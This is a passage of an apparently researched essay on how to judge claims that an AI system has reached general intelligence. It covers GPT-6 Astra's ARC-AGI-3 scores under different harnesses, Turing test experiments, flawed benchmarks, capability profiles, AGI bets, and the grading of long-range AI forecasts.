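The Next Web also reports that Brockman had in mind OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that this description doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Aguilera Briones found the same problem in a similar phrase. The definition in OpenAI's charter concerns economically valuable work instead. Brockman praised Astra's skill at filling in forms and spreadsheets, which is at least relevant to that definition, but he also emphasized ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

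### One model with two scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. Earlier in 2026 the leading models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

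*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports two scores for Astra on the same semi-private set of games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, preserves the private reasoning Astra generates before each move, and condenses the record when a game gets long.

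OpenAI had argued for this second arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI found that the official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

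ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about whether managing one's own memory is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win these games while deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and the human testers could remember their earlier thinking. The adapter is therefore arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, although the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

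One odd result suggests that the lost reasoning matters. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off but only 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort. Perhaps, with no private reasoning to lose, it wrote more of its reasoning in the notes that the harness keeps. Comparing the notes from the two runs could test this explanation.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. If the harness alone explained the result, Sol should have done about as well as Astra once OpenAI gave Sol the same two features.

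| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and long records condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private games), 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

The public games were easier for Sol than the semi-private ones, so the right-hand column probably understates Astra's lead. Both the model and the harness made a large difference. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which credits the model with the harness's effect as well. The Next Web admits doing so. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a very large improvement in one generation.

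Other harnesses may help even more. Strands Agents says that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the company's own harness, against an official score of 30.16 percent. This is a vendor's claim, but if it holds up on the same games, a score of 99.9 percent doesn't distinguish Astra from an older model with better software around it.

Reports also conflict on who can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access it, while The Next Web says any developer can call the features the adapter uses. Both may be right, since a rival could use those features with OpenAI's models but not with its own models.

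### How ARC Prize and others answered

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Few situations at work or at home are like that. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra an AGI.

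ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra the best model the organization had ever tested. Using the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra took an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Its notes recorded objects, controls and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. In a third harness, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote its own tools, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and for moving guards.

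Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he found these notes vindicating. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Expansión reports that he also thinks Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI.

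Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of general intelligence. He was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a fair way for a sceptic to argue, because anyone can look for such tasks. Finding one would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the claim that it meets a definition like that of Chen and colleagues, which requires matching only almost all of them.

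Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doubted OpenAI's figures more generally and accused the company of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. *Fortune* had found that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publication. For example, OpenAI lowered Astra's rate of made-up answers from 4.2 to 2 percent and later put it back to 4.2. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

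Choosing the best run added only a point or two to the ARC-AGI-3 score, compared with 37 points from choosing the adapter. All six adapter runs scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent, which matches ARC Prize's result with the adapter at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent figure matches the result at high effort.

### Five conditions for a general conclusion

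Someone who argues from "Astra scored 99.9 percent" to "Astra has general intelligence" is assuming five things:

1. **The test measures the ability in the claim.** ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player learns the rules of unfamiliar games. General intelligence includes much else.
2. **The questions are new to the model.** ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for official scores. It does publish 25 demonstration games, so developers can prepare their models for the format.
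3. **The marking is right.** This is easy in a game with fixed rules, because the software knows whether the player has won.
4. **The comparison with people is fair.** The people need to be of the right kind, with similar help and a reason to try.
5. **The result holds outside the test.** A model that learns games quickly should also learn other things quickly, under less tidy conditions.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. One weak assumption can lower the chance below that by itself. ARC-AGI-3 does well on marking and fairly well on novelty, but the first and last assumptions are doubtful for any claim about intelligence in general.

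ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every environment, but this doesn't mean that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, and leaving out those who failed probably makes the baseline harder to beat. On the other hand, the testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, for a fixed fee plus $5 per completed game. People with more time or more at stake might have done better.

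Efficiency also depends on whether one counts actions or money. Astra needed fewer actions than most people, but it was not cheaper. Its run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus, so the same money would have paid for at least 970 human attempts.

### What a Turing test measures

The first assumption is easiest to examine in the oldest test of machine intelligence. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation would have a good claim to be thinking. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version, in which a judge chats for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. They registered their plans in advance and used two separate groups of participants,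 one of undergraduates and one of people recruited online.

The researchers gave some models a persona, meaning instructions to play a particular kind of human character. The figures below show how often judges mistook each machine for the human.

| Machine | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

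Judges who couldn't tell the machine from the person would choose the machine half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 much more often than that, so they weren't just guessing. Something in its replies seemed more human to them than the real people did. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, scored low, which shows that judges didn't accept just any machine. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the researchers also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

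The experiment provides strong evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence about intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, and a test of intelligence should not rank them as equals, because GPT-4o can write programs and solve mathematical problems while ELIZA can only return stock phrases. The persona also roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable. Benjamin Bergen told the university that the models succeeded partly by making the mistakes a human would make, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is.

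The persona also makes it unclear how much credit the model deserves, as the harness does in ARC-AGI-3. People worked out which character would be convincing and described it to the model. Bergen suspects that the models are better at appearing human than at working out how to do so.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Errors in a test can also make a capable system look incapable. OpenAI found flaws in 82 or so of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, so at least about 16 percent of the set is flawed. If the flawed tests always rejected a perfect programmer's solutions, that programmer would score no more than about 84 percent. A sceptic would be wrong to take such a score as proof that the programmer couldn't solve the remaining problems.

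The same flaws make very high scores suspicious. A model that scored 95 percent would have to pass most of the flawed tests, and the simplest way to pass them is to reproduce a memorised official solution. A faulty test can therefore give a system that works out its own solution a lower score than one that has memorised the answers.

FrontierMath had a similar problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the old version. The actual maximum was presumably higher, since some errors would not have affected the marking. But anyone who used the old scores to argue that models had reached a limit was relying on a faulty answer key. Astra's score of 98 percent is from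 the corrected version.

ARC-AGI-3's harness may have misled people, although the test's answer key has no errors. In July, someone could have compared Sol's 13.3 percent on the public games with the average tester's 48 percent and concluded that language models can't learn from experience within a game. But with a harness that kept its reasoning, the same model scored 38.3 percent, not far below the average tester. The low score was accurate for the model with the original harness, but it was poor evidence that the model couldn't learn within a game, and even poorer evidence that language models in general couldn't.

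A failure therefore needs as much checking as a success. Before drawing a conclusion from a failure, a tester can read a sample of the answers marked wrong, have several competent people take the test under the same conditions, and change the harness to see whether the failure persists.

### Scores for separate abilities

Instead of relying on one test, Hendrycks and colleagues look for gaps across ten abilities, each worth ten points.

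| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in speed or either kind of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile because the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90 points but could not store memories would in effect have amnesia.

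*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a total that penalises such gaps. It uses the generalised mean, which for ten scores x₁ to x₁₀ is:

**M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)**

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 percent. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. When p is 1/2, GPT-5 gets about 49 percent, and as p approaches zero, so does its score, because it scores zero on one ability. Combining the results over a range of p values gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. Each score depends on how far one thinks strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory, so neither 57 nor 24 percent is the true distance to AGI.

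Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can write new ones and developers have less to train on. They also suggest rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the originals. But people mark many of the tasks by judgement, so two markers may give the same system different totals.

In August 2026, shortly before Astra came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Those scores can't show that Astra, a much later model, falls short, but they do suggest examining its long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model more text to work from at once, which can create an illusion of generality. Keeping and condensing the record of a game looks like a similar workaround. Astra's 99.9 percent may therefore show that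 it can use a well-kept record, but not that it can learn something one week and still know it the next.

### Tests based on real work

A test that resembles the work people want done would require a weaker assumption about whether its results hold outside the test. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) suggests one, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

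Ng's main objection to existing benchmarks is that developers can tune their models, at least indirectly, to a test set fixed in advance. His test keeps the task secret until it starts. The machine also has to learn during the test, which a list of exam questions does not require.

One pass would show only that the machine can do one job. To test a claim about most or all remote work, judges would have to draw many jobs at random. To be 95 percent confident that a machine could do more than 90 percent of jobs, they would need 29 straight passes, each lasting several days, because a machine that could do exactly 90 percent would pass 29 trials in a row about 4.7 percent of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). They would also need to compare the machine with several professionals per job, since one might be unusually good or bad.

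Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, also wants to replace invented puzzles with reliable performance of real tasks. He says that researchers have repeatedly designed puzzles around their intuitions about intelligence, and then changed their minds about the puzzles when machines solved them. He proposes three kinds of test from data science, the field in which people build statistical models for businesses:

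- **Tests across time.** Developers train a model only on material from before a certain date and see whether it can produce work that people published later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and needed no laboratory.
- **Tests across groups.** Developers remove a subject from the training material in one language and ask the model to write a textbook on it in that language.
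- **Tests of uncertainty.** The model processes documents under a set of office rules that occasionally conflict. It has to notice the conflict and then ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

Hawkins also varies how much help the model gets. The easiest version of the office test names the rules that may conflict and lists the possible responses. The hardest version gives only an instruction to follow the job manual.

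Ng keeps tasks new by keeping them secret, so an outsider can run his test on any model that is for sale. Hawkins's tests across time and groups require control over the model's training data, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation or must train their own model. These tests are also harder to mark, because nobody would expect a model to write the Bitcoin paper word for word, and experts could disagree about whether a different scheme was equally good. The office test avoids both problems, because its designer knows where the rules conflict and can write new rules for every trial. It also checks for the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues found in earlier models.

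Invented puzzles have some advantages over real work as tests. ARC Prize can create games that no one has played, score them without dispute, and give the same games to people. Real work gives better evidence of usefulness, but people have written a great deal about most jobs, so a model can rely more on memory. Because the two kinds of test have different weaknesses, a system that did well on both would have a much stronger claim to intelligence than one that did well on only one.

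### Which claims about Astra the results support

Some evidence from more realistic tasks was available soon after the launch. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office workflows, Astra scored 41.4 percent. These figures come from OpenAI. They show progress, but a model that completes about two workflows in five would need a lot of supervision.

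The independent firm Artificial Analysis found mixed results for Astra. On the firm's version of GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored roughly 80 points below Sol on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that judges comparing the two models' work should prefer Sol's about 61 percent of the time. Astra rose by a similar amount on a test of long tasks that require knowledge. Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into one index, on which Astra at first tied with Sol. The firm soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private questions, and in its table of 7 September Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A ranking that changes this much with the choice of tasks is weak evidence about which model is more generally intelligent.

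By late October there was still little evidence on paid work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, and that it remained open whether the model met the charter's definition.

| Claim about Astra | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|
| It can learn and win unfamiliar games with fixed rules | Supported, most strongly when it keeps its earlier reasoning |
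| It is much better at such games than Sol | Supported by scores on the same harness, 62.7% and 7.8% |
| It needs fewer actions than a typical person who completes a level | Supported with the adapter, on 96% of levels |
| It can win nearly all the games using only its own notes | Contradicted by its 62.7% on the Standard harness |
| It makes things up less often than Sol | Supported by OpenAI's test (12.2% down to 4.2%) and by Artificial Analysis's (92% down to 51%) |
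| It copes reliably with open-ended situations | Open |
| It outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Open, with mixed results on work tasks |
| It matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Open until someone measures all ten |

Astra did better than Sol on both tests of made-up answers, but its rate was 4.2 percent on one and 51 percent on the other. The tests use different questions, so neither figure is a general error rate. The results support the claim that Astra does better than Sol more strongly than any claim about how often Astra is wrong.

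Refuting the last claim in the table could take much less work than confirming it, because a serious gap in one ability would be enough. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a tester could start there by teaching Astra a new procedure and asking for it in a separate session a week later. The tester should do this both with and without Astra's usual memory software. If Astra succeeded only with the software, people would still have to decide whether they were judging the model or the whole system, as they do with its two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

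## Claims whose test lies in the future

A tester could find out within a week whether Astra remembers a new procedure, but nobody can find out before 2030 whether machines will do most paid work by then. In the meantime, people have to decide how seriously to take the forecast. Falsification of such a claim is deferred, meaning that some observation could refute it but nobody can make that observation yet. "Deferred falsification" is a convenient description, not an established term in philosophy. Deferral alone is no reason to suspect a claim, since even a forecast of tomorrow's weather can't be checked until tomorrow.

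The delay does more harm to some claims than to others.

| Case | Example | When an observation could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "AGI by 31 December 2029" | 1 January 2030 |
| Undated | "AGI will exist some day" | Never |
| Conditional | "With ten times the computing power, this method will produce AGI" | Only if someone gets the computing power |
| Tested too late | "A superintelligent machine built by present methods will kill everyone" | Only after someone has built one |

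A dated claim becomes undated when its author lets the deadline pass and keeps saying "soon". Brockman suggested, Axios reported, that people may later date the arrival of AGI to Astra, but he never gave a deadline. Conditions can also make a claim hard to test. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2028 "unless governments slow it down" can blame almost any new regulation if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, so the forecaster has to say beforehand how large a slowdown would count.

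### Hick's two travellers

The philosopher of religion John Hick described a belief that experience could confirm but never refute. In his parable, which Peped's *Extract 4* (2012) reproduces, two men travel along the only road there is. One believes it leads to the Celestial City, the other believes it leads nowhere, and neither has been that way before. Arriving at the city would prove the believer right, but if there is no city and the road never ends, he never reaches a point where he has to admit he was wrong.

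Hick called this eschatological verification, after eschatology, the theology of the last things. Life after death would confirm a belief in life after death, but if death is the end, nobody will be able to discover that the belief was false. Nielsen explains in *Eschatological Verification* that Hick wanted to show that "God exists" is a factual statement which experience could verify, not to prove that God exists. *Eschatological Falsification* (2008) argues that on Hick's own assumptions the statement is also falsifiable. For instance, we can imagine waking after death in a world with a quite different ruler.

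Like Hick's example of life after death, the claim "AGI will exist some day" can be confirmed if true but never refuted if false, although believers can look for signs of progress in the meantime. The reverse holds for forecasts that superintelligence will cause human extinction, which would be refuted if people built a superintelligent machine and survived it, but which nobody would be left to confirm if they were right.

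### What a forecaster owes in the meantime

Predictions are easy to make, and people tend to remember only the few that come true. Wired gave this as the reason Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up the Long Bets Foundation, which publishes the terms of wagers and tracks them until they are settled, even if that takes five decades.

Someone who asks others to wait for the evidence should first state what observation will settle the matter (the resolution criteria), set a date, and name someone else as judge. If the date is far off, they should also make interim predictions, which are useful only where people with rival views expect something different.

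In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, which ended its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". This prediction had a date but no criteria, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it was the only one of the nine without a definition. The omission is unfortunate because the report is otherwise careful about scoring. It grades its own predictions every year and counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. Of the previous year's ten, it scored two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

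Lee contrasts Benaich's forecast with that of LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform professionals in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date is 2050. The 23-year gap between the two forecasts may reflect both a disagreement about machines and different definitions of AGI, but nobody can tell how much each contributes without knowing Benaich's definition.

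Predictions whose deadlines have passed are also easier to grade when they define their terms. *2025 in AI predictions* graded Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by 2025 as mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to 100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, and defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. His claim was false. Many people would reject his definition, but it let others grade his prediction without an argument.

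In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. The chess forecast was easy to judge and wrong, since no machine beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The forecasts about music and mathematics were more open to dispute because they depended on what people would call valuable or important. The missed chess deadline showed only that the date was wrong. Anyone who concluded in 1968 that machines would never win at chess would have been mistaken too.

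### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has tried for years to get optimists to commit to predictions about AI. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI. On 30 December 2024, Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to terms for a bet with Marcus. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

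| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

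If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At these odds Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is:

**20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 percent**

Marcus could therefore have taken the bet even if he thought he would probably lose, and a note on the terms warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. The 91 percent figure is not a reliable measure of Brundage's confidence either. Both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation.

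The terms address several possible disputes in advance. Ten separate systems cannot share the tasks, though some tailoring is allowed. The men will agree on a panel of judges, who may take months to decide and consult anyone they like. A task counts if it was feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work given as a possible threshold. This protects Brundage if no company attempts an unprofitable task, but the judges may have to rule on something nobody has done.

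They revised one criterion before there were any results to dispute. The mathematician Daniel Litt had doubts about the proof-conversion task, so the terms now restrict it to proofs that rely on material already in formal libraries or within easy reach of it. The AI has to get 20 out of 20 right.

A win for Brundage would be much more informative than a win for Marcus. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But a system may fail only two tasks, and three of the ten call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. An AI that did the other seven perfectly but failed those three would still lose Brundage the bet. Most people would also fall short of eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses Marcus of shifting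 to them after helping to develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The first objection is fair, but the second is mistaken because the bet predates that definition.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a post he called very tentative that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given an early look at the model while sceptics had not. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but "almost any new video game" covers far more than puzzles on a grid. The computer-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October are relevant to the last task, but they were versions of its model's own results, and the bet requires proofs from the existing literature. The judges could reasonably want more evidence in both cases.

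Marcus also made an interim forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 54 forecasters at an early stage gave him an 83 percent chance of winning, in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The site's users were much more optimistic about single tasks. They gave a 99 percent chance that an AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that one would convert arbitrary proofs. These figures can be consistent, since Brundage needs eight tasks to be solved and has two years less.

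### The Turing test bet for 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a much longer bet, the first that Long Bets would administer. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, under which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029.

Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with the computer and with each of three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. For the computer to pass, at least two judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the people. In Jones and Bergen's main experiment, the judges who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person had five minutes.

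Even a machine that nobody could tell from a human would meet the ranking condition only about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count as a success. Like a fourth person secretly put in the computer's place, it would have to come first or second out of four.

The number of trials the machine must pass could therefore decide the bet. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't say how to combine them, so the committee that writes the detailed procedures will have to choose. With three trials, a perfect imitation of a person would meet the ranking condition about 88 percent of the time if one pass is enough (1 − 0.5³), and about 13 percent of the time if it has to pass all three (0.5³).

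In other respects the rules are well suited to a wait of 27 years. They define a human as people understood the term in 2001, without implants or genetic enhancement, so that nobody can change the standard later. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on the committee or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints the person who best represents his views. The rules can change only on four stated grounds, such as unfairness or a procedure that proves unworkable.

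*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the bet to Metaculus, where 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. A win would show that a machine can pass as human under long, expert questioning, which is better evidence of intelligence than passing in a short chat. Whether it would also show general intelligence depends on the argument about behaviour and mechanism, which the bet does not address.

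### How much a missed deadline counts

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of AGI within four years, spread evenly at 20 percent a year. The remaining 20 percent covers every later date and the possibility that it never comes. After two years without AGI, 40 of the original 80 points are gone, and the chance for the remaining two years is:

**0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 2/3**

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving within four years, spread evenly over those years. If AGI has not arrived after two years, the chance that it will arrive by the deadline falls to two thirds. After three years, it is one half. The forecaster should grow less confident of the deadline every year, although the chance of AGI in the coming year keeps going up. A forecaster who still says "80 percent by the original date" after two years without AGI needs to have found new evidence.

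If the deadline passes, the forecaster did badly, and the Brier score is a common measure of how badly:

**Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. We can compare this forecaster with a rival who said 5 percent.

| Result | Score for 80% | Score for 5% | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in time | 0.04 | 0.9025 | The 80% forecast, by 16 to 1 |
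| The deadline passes | 0.64 | 0.0025 | The 5% forecast, by 4.75 to 1 |

The last column shows the likelihood ratio. The rival gave a 95 percent chance to what happened and the first forecaster gave it 20 percent, so the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give the rival's forecast about an 83 percent chance of being the better one. The result counts clearly against the first forecast but doesn't refute it, because events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. Three such misses on unrelated questions would give a combined ratio of about 107 to 1.

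This arithmetic applies to an argument that will probably start at the end of 2027. In *AI #194*, thezvi expects people to say that a normal 2027 discredits everyone who warned of upheaval that year. He thinks these forecasters should lose about as much credibility as the statistician Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 American presidential election. Silver gave Clinton about a 71 percent chance, while others gave her 99 percent, so her victory would have favoured the others by only 0.99/0.71, or 1.4 to 1. The comparison suits people who put the chance of upheaval in 2027 at around 30 percent. It doesn't defend anyone who put it at 80 percent, or anyone who predicted "AGI 2027" without giving a probability.

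Forecasters also change their dates before the deadline arrives. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously, so listeners have some reason to treat the dates as advocacy as well as prediction.

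The dates on Metaculus have moved much further. Around 2020 its users' median forecast for the first general AI system was after mid-century, and by July 2026 it was October 2032. Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, and the users were not simply redefining the event, because Metaculus fixes its criteria in writing. But a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they reacted too slowly, since people who expect next year's news to bring the date forward should bring it forward now.

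### Grading AI 2027 before 2027

Detailed scenarios give critics something to check early. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own programming and research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

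In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each quantitative result as a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
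| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which shifted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

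The 65 percent figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. It is an average over categories, while the average over individual predictions is 75 percent and their median is 84. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central. That reason is sensible, but the choice changes the result by up to 19 points. The project's grade for its prediction about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete is also uncertain, because the graph it originally published contained an error. The grade is 0.66 using the original graph and 1.04 using the corrected one. I think 0.66 is fairer because readers in 2025 saw the original.

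The miss on SWE-bench Verified may also be weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the benchmark's faulty tests may have kept even a perfect programmer just below 85 percent.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) checked an essay that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and judged 7 of its 9 predictions for 2022 entirely correct, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Predictions usually get worse the further ahead they reach, so getting 44 percent of specific claims right three years out is impressive. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded another essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Most usefully, it states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

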